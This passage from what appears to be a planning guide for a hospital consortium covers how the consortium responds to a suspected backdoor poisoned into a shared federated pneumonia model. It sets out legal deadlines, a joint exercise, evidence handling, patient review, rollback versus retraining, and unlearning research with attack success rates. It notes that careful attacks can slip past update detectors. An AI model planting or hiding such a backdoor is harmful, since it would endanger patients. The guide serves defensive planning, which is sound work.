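Those rules place the main duty on the manufacturer, and a consortium may not have an obvious one. If ten hospitals trained the model and a research institute released it, each could believe that another was responsible. The EU exempts devices that a hospital makes for its own use, unless the hospital transfers them to another legal entity, so a network that sends one model to ten hospitals probably can't rely on the exemption. The members should name the legal manufacturer before they release the model. While the model is only a research project and nobody uses it for patients, the ordinary device-reporting duties generally don't apply.

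Most of these duties apply only when patient data is exposed or when patients are harmed or likely to be harmed. If testers find a backdoor before release, and the intruder never opened a patient's record, the law may not require hospital 7 to tell anyone, except perhaps under NIS2 if it is in the EU. The other nine hospitals would still need to know, so the consortium agreement has to give them the right to be told.

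### One event with several clocks

Suppose hospital 7 is in New York and hospital 2 is in Berlin. Both use a released version of the pneumonia model, and the coordinator is the model's legal manufacturer. All times are in Berlin time.

| When they learn of it | What they learn | Deadlines that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 December 2026, 15:00 | Hospital 7 finds that a stolen account opened and relabelled the X-rays of 400 children | HIPAA: patients by 5 February 2027, HHS by 1 March |
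| Thursday 10 December, 10:00 | Hospital 7 tells the coordinator, which immediately tells hospital 2 that the model may miss pneumonia in children | NIS2, for hospital 2: early warning by Friday 10:00, notification by Sunday 10:00, final report by 13 January. Device rules, for the coordinator: 25 December in the EU, unless the holiday extends it, and 9 January in the US |
| Monday 14 December, 16:00 | Hospital 2 learns that the intruder also copied its stored updates from the coordinator | GDPR, for hospital 2: Thursday 17 December, 16:00, if the updates could reveal patient data |

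Hospital 7 knew 67 hours before hospital 2 did, yet hospital 2 has the earliest deadline. Hospital 7's lawyers could correctly advise that HIPAA gave the hospital weeks. During those 67 hours, radiologists in Berlin kept using a model that might miss pneumonia in children.

If the agreement had included the four-hour clause, hospital 2 would have learned of the problem by 19:00 on Monday. Its early warning would then have been due by 19:00 on Tuesday, if it judged the incident significant. Some members may resist quick notice because a warning from one hospital can trigger a legal deadline for another. The first message should contain only the facts and what to do with the model, so that each recipient can decide for itself what its own law requires.

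Even if the CIRCIA rule had been in force and had covered the incident, it would not have required hospital 7 to notify Berlin. It would have required a report to CISA, a US government agency, by 15:00 on Thursday, five hours after hospital 2 heard the news.

Deadlines can also depend on where the altered records are held and on the coordinator's legal role. If the intruder had relabelled the X-rays in Berlin, the GDPR deadline would have started running as soon as hospital 2 discovered the change, because altering personal data can be a breach. Under HIPAA, if the coordinator acts as hospital 7's agent, the 60 days begin when the coordinator discovers the breach, even if nobody has told the hospital. The council's guide advises hospitals to ask their lawyers whether sending updates counts as disclosing patient information. The members need the answer before training starts because it affects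 which of these duties the coordinator has.

### Sharing information under pressure

A hospital that finds an intruder has reasons to delay reporting it. It may be wrong, its lawyers worry about lawsuits, and its managers worry about press coverage. The agreement can reduce these worries by stating that a notice is not an admission of fault, that members must keep it confidential, and that the sender can correct it later. Openness can also help an organization's reputation. After an attack on the medical device maker Stryker in early 2026, the council called the company's timely communication exemplary.

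US law offers some protection, but members cannot count on it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields organisations from liability when they share information about threats in the ways it allows. It expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress did not revive it until 12 November (JD Supra, *On the Sixth Day of Data*). A stopgap keeps the protections in place until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups have asked for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). In the example, hospital 7 shared its news one day before the stopgap's end date. Without another extension, this law would not have protected the same message a week later, so the contract's confidentiality terms need to provide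 enough protection on their own.

Each hospital should name a security contact, a clinical contact and a legal contact, each with a deputy. That makes 60 people for ten hospitals, and every few months some of them will change jobs. The coordinator should call every number once a quarter and keep a paper copy of the list, because ransomware can lock the electronic one.

The members also need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the platform or on hospital email. Otherwise, an intruder at the coordinator could read their plans for removing the intruder or send a false order to restart. A separate messaging service works if its accounts don't use the hospitals' logins. Anyone who receives an order to stop or restart training should call the sender back on the number in the list.

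Labels make it clear how far a message may travel. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol:

| Label | Who may see it | Example from hospital 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The named recipients only | The employee whose account the intruder used |
| Amber | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | Fingerprints of the suspect updates |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community | Internet addresses and tools the intruder used |
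| Clear | Anyone | "Do not rely on model version 50 for children" |

A clinical warning must not carry a red or amber label merely because the investigation behind it does, so the sender should write the warning and the technical details as separate messages.

Information with a green label can go to Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre for sharing threat information. Health-ISAC can warn hospitals outside the consortium, which may face the same intruder or use the same supplier. It cannot decide whether to suspend hospital 7. Its members may know little about poisoned models, so the consortium should explain what the attack did to the model as well as how the intruder got in.

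US members can also report voluntarily to CISA, which can protect what they submit from public disclosure. On its new form from November 2026, they state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describe the attacker's behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. They can fill in the form faster if they use the same terms in their own incident records.

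### A joint exercise

Health-ISAC ran seven exercises with hospitals and other members for its 2025 after-action report. It found that organisations need a clear process for declaring an incident and a way to communicate outside their usual systems. Technical staff, operational staff and leaders had to coordinate, and legal duties, public statements and decisions about ransom payments complicated the response. The exercises also revealed gaps in coordination between cybersecurity and physical security teams.

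The US health sector's first national exercise, held in July 2026, provides a practical format. It was an online discussion that ran for four hours on each of two days and averaged more than 500 participants, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026). The scenario disrupted login systems and outside services, and organisations could adapt it to their own circumstances.

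The ten hospitals could use the same two half-days for the scenario below. The facilitator announces each event without warning and records the times.

| Time | Event | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 0:00 | An alarm flags hospital 7's update, and its node shows an unexplained login | The duty officer declares an incident and suspends hospital 7 within 30 minutes, with the evidence in writing |
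| 0:45 | The facilitator announces that the intruder can read hospital email and the platform's messages | All ten security contacts answer on the outside channel within 30 minutes |
| 1:30 | A caller who claims to be the duty officer tells hospital 3 to reconnect hospital 7 | Hospital 3 calls back on the listed number before doing anything |
| 2:15 | Door records show that a contractor entered hospital 7's server room at night | The physical security team gives the records to the cybersecurity lead within an hour |
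| 3:15 | Hospitals 4 and 9 report that they received different models | Three hospitals suspend the coordinator, and the deputy takes over within 30 minutes |
| Day 2, 0:00 | Hospital 2 reports that the model missed pneumonia in three children | A radiologist on duty at every hospital confirms the warning within two hours |
| 1:00 | Hospital 7's lawyer asks everyone to keep quiet for a week, and a journalist calls hospital 5 | Members still send notices within four hours, and only the agreed spokesperson answers the journalist |
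| 2:00 | The intruder demands money and threatens to reveal the trigger | Hospital 7 names who decides about payment and tells the other members before it answers |
| 3:00 | Each hospital writes down whom it must notify, and by when | The ten lists match an answer key that the members' lawyers prepared |

The members should agree on the pass criteria before the exercise. The whole exercise should count as a failure if they do not suspend hospital 7, do not reach all the contacts, or do not warn a radiologist at every hospital, because patients could be harmed. For any other failure, the members can name a person to fix it within 60 days and then repeat that event.

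Some parts of the exercise should be real, because in a discussion a participant can say "we would call the radiologist on duty" without discovering that the number is out of date. The clinical safety lead should send a test message, clearly marked as one, and a hospital should actually disconnect a node that holds no patient data. Participants in the national exercise praised it and found it useful for planning, but members need the recorded times to judge whether a warning would arrive in time. They can also compare those times from one year to the next.

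## Responding to a suspected poisoned model across hospitals

Suppose the ten hospitals are training version 2 of the pneumonia model, with one two-hour round each night. In round 38, an alarm flags hospital 7's update for its unusual direction, and the coordinator leaves it out of the average. Reviewers check the saved updates and find the same direction, more faintly, in everything hospital 7 has sent since round 31. Hospitals 1, 2, 4 and 5 have been using version 1 with patients for 60 days. Hospital 7 also took part in the earlier run that trained version 1.

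The response has to start before anyone knows whether hospital 7 has an intruder or a new scanner. The times below are suggested targets.

| Time after the alarm | Who acts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | The coordinator's duty officer | Whether to declare an incident, suspend hospital 7 and pause all training |
| 2 hours | Security leads at the coordinator and hospital 7 | Which credentials to revoke |
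| 4 hours | The consortium's clinical safety lead and a named clinician at each of the four hospitals | Whether to switch off version 1 |
| Day 1 | Hospital 7's security team and an outside investigator | What to copy before anyone rebuilds the node |
| Days 1 to 14 | Patient safety officers at the four hospitals | Which X-rays to read again and which patients to call back |
| From day 1 | Each hospital's legal and privacy contacts | Whom to notify |
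| Day 3 | The three-person on-call panel | Whether to return to a checkpoint or start again |
| About week 3 | The clinical lead at each hospital | Whether to use the repaired model |
| Later | The nine other hospitals | Whether to readmit hospital 7 |

### Using procedures written for one organisation

The governance guide from the Health Sector Coordinating Council includes a playbook template for six categories of AI incident: model failure, model compromise, data poisoning, privacy breach, unauthorised action by an AI agent, and supply chain compromise. For each one, a hospital writes down the warning signs, the containment steps, how to assess harm to patients, what evidence to keep, whom to notify, and how to recover and review.

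The ten hospitals could put the same event in different categories. For hospital 7, falsified updates are a model compromise, and also a privacy breach if the intruder opened records. Hospital 2 receives a bad model from outside, which fits supply chain compromise. If a new scanner caused the problem, it is a model failure. If each hospital chose its own category, they could follow three different procedures, so the duty officer should set one category for all of them. "Suspected model compromise" is the safest starting category because it is easier to relax a response than to recover deleted evidence.

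The template should also count an abnormal update as a warning sign by itself. Its current signs of model failure include a fall in accuracy and clinicians overriding the model more often, and its signs of model compromise include unexplained changes in output, but a backdoor may cause none of these before someone uses it.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025) covers all kinds of cyber incidents. According to the guidance, partner organisations that handle an attack together are usually "peers without authority over each other", who can share technical information and pool resources. This is true of the ten hospitals. But neither NIST's guidance nor the council's template has a procedure for decisions that such peers must make jointly.

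| Question | Template or NIST guidance | What the ten hospitals need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | One incident commander, normally the hospital's security chief | The duty officer leads on the shared model; each hospital's commander leads on its own systems |
| Who takes the model out of use? | The security chief or chief medical officer | Each hospital decides for itself, but all receive the same warning at the same time |
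| Which copy is safe to restore? | Check backups for signs of compromise first | One agreed date for the start of the attack, based largely on hospital 7's records |
| When is it over? | Somebody has found and fixed the cause, and the model passes its tests again | Separate conditions for using the model and for readmitting hospital 7 |

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) lists a planned playbook on recovering from AI incidents, with secure, verifiable model backups among its topics. Planners should check whether the playbook has been published before writing their own.

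### The first four hours

NIST's first step is to verify that an incident has occurred and estimate its severity and urgency. The duty officer cannot verify much in 30 minutes, because repeating hospital 7's training alone takes two hours. But pausing for a false alarm delays version 2 by only a night or two, which is much less harmful than waiting during a real attack and giving an intruder more time near patient records.

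The duty officer should pause training at all ten hospitals, even though the alarm concerns only hospital 7. NIST warns that responders who search only the known target can underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere. Every node runs the same platform, so each hospital should search its own node for the account names, internet addresses and files that investigators find at hospital 7. Otherwise, the other nine could spend days retraining the model while one of their own nodes is also compromised.

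Investigators may prefer to watch the intruder for a while before intervening. NIST accepts that this can produce better evidence, but advises consulting lawyers first and warns that the intruder may use the delay to get further. In a hospital, the intruder could reach patient records, so watching is defensible only on a node that the security team has already cut off from the image archive. Pausing training may also alert the intruder, who stops receiving a new model every night, so investigators have to start copying evidence at the same moment.

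The security leads should then revoke the node's certificate, the accounts of hospital 7's researchers and administrators, and the database passwords the node's jobs use, and cancel its queued jobs, all in one step. If they revoke the certificate on Monday and the staff accounts on Tuesday, an intruder who holds both has a day to create another way in.

The decision about version 1 is harder because nobody has found anything wrong with it. The four hospitals each take 50 chest X-rays a day, and 5% show pneumonia, so every day of waiting exposes 200 more patients, about ten of them with pneumonia, to a suspect model. The council's guide suggests that contracts require suppliers to report a compromised model within 72 hours. By then the hospitals would have taken 600 X-rays. Switching the model off does less harm if radiologists can work without it, as the availability goal in the threat model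 requires. The guide recommends that hospitals test this at least once a year, and warns that staff can lose the skill when they rely on a model for long.

The model's earlier results remain after it is switched off. If it sorts the reading queue, X-rays it marked as healthy may still be at the bottom. Each hospital should return these X-rays to their normal place in the queue and tell radiologists to ignore the model's markings.

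### Keeping the evidence before anyone rebuilds the node

The council's guide requires hospitals to save the model, its configuration and the logs before any repair. Hospital 7's IT department will want to wipe and reinstall the node, the usual way to remove an intruder, but that would destroy the best evidence of when the intruder arrived, and the choice of repair depends on that date. A sensible order is to disconnect the node but leave it running, copy its memory, then its disks, then the history of label changes from the archive, and only then rebuild. NIST adds that investigators should record everything they do and protect those records from changes, since the case may end in a prosecution.

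The coordinator freezes its own archive, which by the earlier formula holds 1 + 38 × 11 = 419 checkpoints and updates. It should keep checkpoints 31 to 38, clearly marked as not for release. They show what the attack did to the model, and the network can continue from them if hospital 7 turns out to be innocent.

Suppose investigators know by day 3 that repeating Hospital 7's training for round 38 did not reproduce the update the coordinator received, so a new scanner cannot explain that update. Login records also show that a stolen administrator account first reached the node on the night of round 27, four rounds before the first visible sign. However, that account could edit the records, which go back only 90 days. Version 1 finished training five months ago, so nobody can show that the intruder was absent then.

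### Finding the patients whom the model may have harmed

The council's guide includes questions about which patients an incident may have affected, which clinical decisions relied on the model, and over what period. For version 1, the period is all 60 days. In that time, the four hospitals took 12,000 chest X-rays (4 hospitals × 50 a day × 60 days), about 600 of them from patients with pneumonia.

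The X-rays to worry about most are those the model called healthy. If it normally finds 90% of pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of the other X-rays, it called 10,320 healthy. Reading all of them again at two minutes each would take 344 hours. The patient safety officers can put them in order of urgency:

1. The last seven days come first, because pneumonia is an acute illness and these patients may still need treatment. About 1,204 X-rays from that week carry a "healthy" result, which means ten hours of reading at each hospital.
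2. Among the older X-rays, about 90 show children, the group in which hospital 7 has the most influence on the model. Reading them takes three hours.
3. For everyone else, staff search the records for patients who returned with pneumonia within 30 days, and read those X-rays again.
4. A radiologist reads a random sample of 300 from the remainder. If none shows pneumonia, up to 1% of the remainder, or about 90 patients, could still have it.

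Finding missed cases does not prove an attack, because version 1 would miss about seven of the 70 or so patients with pneumonia in the last week even if it were working properly. If the second reading finds seven missed cases, the model worked as tested, at least on patients without a trigger, but 30 would mean something is wrong.

A radiologist also read each of these X-rays, so the model's mistake harmed a patient only if it influenced the radiologist or delayed the reading. Hospitals can determine whether either happened only if they stored the model's output, version and timestamp with the radiologist's report. A hospital that kept only the final report can find missed pneumonia but can't tell whether the model contributed to it.

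Hospital 7 needs its own search even though it never used version 1. If the intruder changed reports in its archive, a doctor may treat a patient based on a false report, even if no model is involved.

Each hospital works out its own legal deadlines from the list it prepared beforehand. The main danger at this stage is that the four hospitals give their patients conflicting accounts. They should agree on the facts they share (the dates, the number of X-rays, what staff are checking) and avoid the word "poisoned" until investigators have established that version 1 was poisoned. Patients whose second reading shows pneumonia should hear from their own doctor before they get a letter.

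### Returning to a checkpoint or starting again

All the repairs below leave out hospital 7. The costs use the earlier figure of €2,000 per round.

| Repair | Rounds to run | Time without breaks | Cost | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from checkpoint 30 | 20 | 40 hours | €40,000 | The poisoning began after round 30 |
| Continue from checkpoint 26 | 24 | 48 hours | €48,000 | The poisoning began after round 26 |
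| Start again | 50 | 100 hours | €100,000 | The first model file and the training program are clean |

Training had twelve rounds left to run anyway, so the extra training time is 16, 24 or 76 hours. Each repair also requires the other nine hospitals to be free of intruders.

The network should restore the last checkpoint from before the intruder had access, which on the known facts is checkpoint 26. Although the first sign of the attack came in round 31, checkpoint 30 may not be safe, because an intruder who had the node from round 27 could have begun with changes too small to notice. Restoring checkpoint 26 instead of 30 loses only eight more hours. NIST's advice to check backups before restoring them also applies to checkpoints, so the coordinator compares the checkpoint's fingerprint with the copies that two hospitals keep.

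Continuing from checkpoint 26 still relies on login records that the intruder could have edited. For a model that doctors will use, the panel should start training again, mainly because this adds only about two days. Either way, the model needs a period of silent use to collect 300 pneumonia cases, which takes about two weeks because the nine hospitals see about 22 such patients a day between them. The model would be back after about 16 days if training continued from checkpoint 26, and after about 18 if it started again. Not having to trust the login records is worth the extra time and €52,000. If the model were only a research project, or each training round took a week, checkpoint 26 might be the better choice.

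The council's guide requires that, before a model returns to service, someone has found and fixed the cause and the model has again passed its original performance tests, along with a test on data representative of the incident period. The original tests would not reveal a backdoor, so the network should add the trigger search and outside test that it uses for any release. Having to find the cause could also delay the repair, since only hospital 7 can find out how the intruder got in. If the other nine hospitals start again without hospital 7 and their own nodes are clean, they don't have to wait for its findings.

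The repaired model will probably perform worse on children's X-rays, because most of them come from hospital 7. The clinical leads may have to approve version 2 for adults only. Version 1 stays off, since nobody can confirm that it is safe.

### Removing an attack without retraining

Federated unlearning is a group of methods for removing one participant's influence from a trained model with less work than retraining it. Taking hospital 7's saved updates out of the sum and keeping the rest fails because the other hospitals calculated their updates from models that hospital 7 had already changed. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this that replayed only the remaining participants' saved updates, and the resulting models did little better than guessing.

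Their own method corrects each saved update before reusing it. In round $t$, let $\bar w_t$ be the old shared model, $\hat w_t$ the one under repair, and $\bar g_t^k$ the gradient that hospital $k$ sent originally. The coordinator estimates what hospital $k$ would send now as

$$\hat g_t^k = \bar g_t^k + H_t^k\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

where $H_t^k$ describes how quickly that hospital's gradient changes as the model changes. With a single parameter, suppose the old gradient was 0.10 at a value of 0.60, and $H$ is 0.5. If the repaired model is at 0.52, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.52 − 0.60) = 0.06. The hospitals do no work in such a round. To stop errors from building up, they train normally in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that and the last five, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

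In a test on handwritten digits with 40 attackers among 100 participants, the repair reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%, the same as full retraining. The participants did 88% less work than in full retraining, but the original training had lasted 2,000 rounds. The ten hospitals have saved updates for 38 rounds and would need normal training in at least 33 of the 50 rounds. That would take 66 hours, longer than continuing from checkpoint 26. The repair's estimates also assume that an update is a single gradient, but each hospital's update combines 200 steps.

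*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, also on handwritten digits, with six of the 20 participants acting as attackers.

| Method | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.8% | 97.8% | |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |
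| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |

FedRecover took longer than the retraining it was meant to replace. One likely reason is that Cao and colleagues counted only the participants' work, while this comparison measured total time. FedEraser combines the size of each old update with a direction from new training, and Crab does this only for selected rounds. *FedUP* (2025), which proposes another method, states that FedEraser cannot operate when participants are malicious. The 1.1% in the table suggests it can, at least against a simple backdoor.

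FAUN is the researchers' own method. It averages each attacker's last ten updates, uses a small clean dataset to find a nearby direction that does more harm, and subtracts the result from the model for ten rounds. Ordinary training without the attackers then restores accuracy. The process took a quarter as many rounds as the original training, which for the ten hospitals would mean 12 or 13 rounds and about 25 hours. FAUN relies on attackers pushing the model in a consistent direction until training ends. If an intruder planted a backdoor in round 28 and sent normal updates afterwards, the last ten updates might contain nothing useful.

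Both papers report very low backdoor success after repair, but hospitals should be careful with that evidence. The researchers planted the triggers themselves, so they could add them to test images and count how often the backdoor worked. The ten hospitals don't know the trigger, so they could not measure whether unlearning had removed it. Neither paper used medical images. When a complete restart takes 100 hours, the hospitals have little reason to accept this uncertainty. Unlearning makes more sense when a model takes weeks to train, or when an honest hospital leaves and wants its influence removed.

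Secure aggregation may rule out both FedRecover and FAUN. FedRecover needs every hospital's saved updates and FAUN needs the attacker's, but the coordinator would have only 38 sums of the hospitals' updates. Mohammed and colleagues note that investigations are also harder in federated learning, partly because the privacy protections hide who changed what. Checkpoints survive in every case, so it would still be possible to return to one or to start again.

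### Cutting off and reconnecting Change Healthcare

In February 2024, a ransomware attack hit Change Healthcare, which performs more than 100 critical functions for US health care, including processing insurance claims. Hospitals and insurers across the country had to decide whether to disconnect from the company, and later when to reconnect. There is no comparable case with a poisoned model, so this attack is the best precedent for how a large group of institutions responds to one compromised partner.

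Within days, the American Hospital Association (2024) advised its members to weigh the risk of connecting or reconnecting against the disruption from cutting off systems that the attack had not affected. The association's *AHA Testimony for Energy and Commerce Subcommittee Hearing on Cybersecurity* (2024) cites a March survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in which 74% reported a direct impact on patient care, such as delays in authorising necessary treatment, and 94% reported a financial impact. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. Workarounds also cost money. HFMA's *Healthcare Business Trends* describes a survey of 146 health system executives, 83% of whom had additional costs. These figures cover the whole outage, so they don't measure how much of the harm came from waiting for proof that the systems were safe.

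Change Healthcare, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, had some systems running again within weeks. It launched new claims software on 18 March and offered third-party assessments with it, according to the Nebraska Hospital Association. By the end of the month it was urging more insurers to use the restored systems (KFF Health News, *Change Restores Systems But Has Ways To Go With Recovery, Notifications*, 2024). On 16 April, almost two months after the attack, some Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers were reconnecting to individual applications, but others were not. Those insurers cited a lack of direction from the company and the absence of detailed, independent attestations that each restored system was safe (Becker's, *Some Blues not reconnecting to Change Healthcare, BCBS Association says*).

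The insurers wanted an assurance for each system, so a general one did not satisfy them. Evidently the two sides had never agreed on what would count as proof. The ten hospitals can settle this in advance by writing down which systems an attestation must cover and who may issue it.

Each organization's delay also gave others a reason to wait. One vendor had its own connection working again by 27 March, but noted that this was useful only if enough insurers also reconnected, and few had (Zenith's *EDI Services Restoration Update* (2024)). Hospitals in a federated network have an even stronger reason to decide jointly, because the shared model averages their contributions and hospital 2 cannot accept it while refusing hospital 7's part.

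The comparison is limited because Change Healthcare was hard to replace, which put its customers under great pressure to reconnect early. The other nine hospitals can train without hospital 7 for months, though doing so disadvantages mainly children.

### Readmitting hospital 7

The conditions for readmission follow from what the intruder could reach. Hospital 7 should meet all of these before its updates count again:

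1. It has closed the route the intruder used. If nobody can find the route, it has rebuilt every system that the stolen account could reach. NIST notes that a very skilled intruder may make it necessary to replace the hardware.
2. It has new credentials, and the old ones fail when the coordinator tries them at all ten nodes.
3. An outside firm has attested separately that the node, the image archive, the label records and the login system are clean, with the date and the checks it made.
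4. Staff have compared the X-rays and labels with a backup from before the first known access, and explained or reversed every difference.
5. The rebuilt node and a second machine produce the same update from the same data.
6. In five trial rounds, the coordinator checks hospital 7's updates but leaves them out of the average.

The trial rounds are the weakest of the six conditions. If a detector catches 80% of the bad updates from a crude attack, it has a 0.03% chance of missing five in a row. If it catches only 5% of those from a careful attack, like the Min-Max attack in the earlier simulation, the chance is 77%. A clean trial therefore can't replace the third and fourth conditions.

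The other nine hospitals should have to decide within 14 days of receiving the evidence, and to readmit a hospital that meets the conditions. Otherwise, a competitor could keep that hospital out by asking for another report. If hospital 7 returns after version 2 is released, the network can train that version for more rounds to recover the performance lost on children, then test the result as a new release.

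The conditions concern the state of hospital 7's systems. Nobody has to prove who was at fault, which matters because some investigations will end without an answer.

| Finding | What hospital 7 must do | What the network must do |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder | Meet all six conditions | Share the retraining costs as agreed |
| No clear answer, for example because logs are missing | Meet all six conditions | Record no finding against the hospital, and share the costs equally |
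| A harmless cause, such as a new scanner | Show that the repeated training matches and that the X-rays and labels are intact | Readmit it in the next round, without a trial, and correct the record |

False alarms from honest hospitals will not be rare. When one occurs, the coordinator should send a correction to everyone who received the original warning, including any authority or patient. If a new scanner caused the alarm, the coordinator should also adjust the detector to it, or the same alarm will return the following night.

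The frozen checkpoints are useful if investigators clear hospital 7. Suppose the network has restarted without it and reached round 20 by then. Finishing the new run would take 30 more rounds, or 60 hours. The coordinator can instead recompute round 38 with the omitted update and finish in 12 more rounds, or 24 hours, with all ten hospitals. This also keeps the children's X-rays contributing to the model. The network would not have this option if it had deleted checkpoints 31 to 38 on the first day as a precaution.
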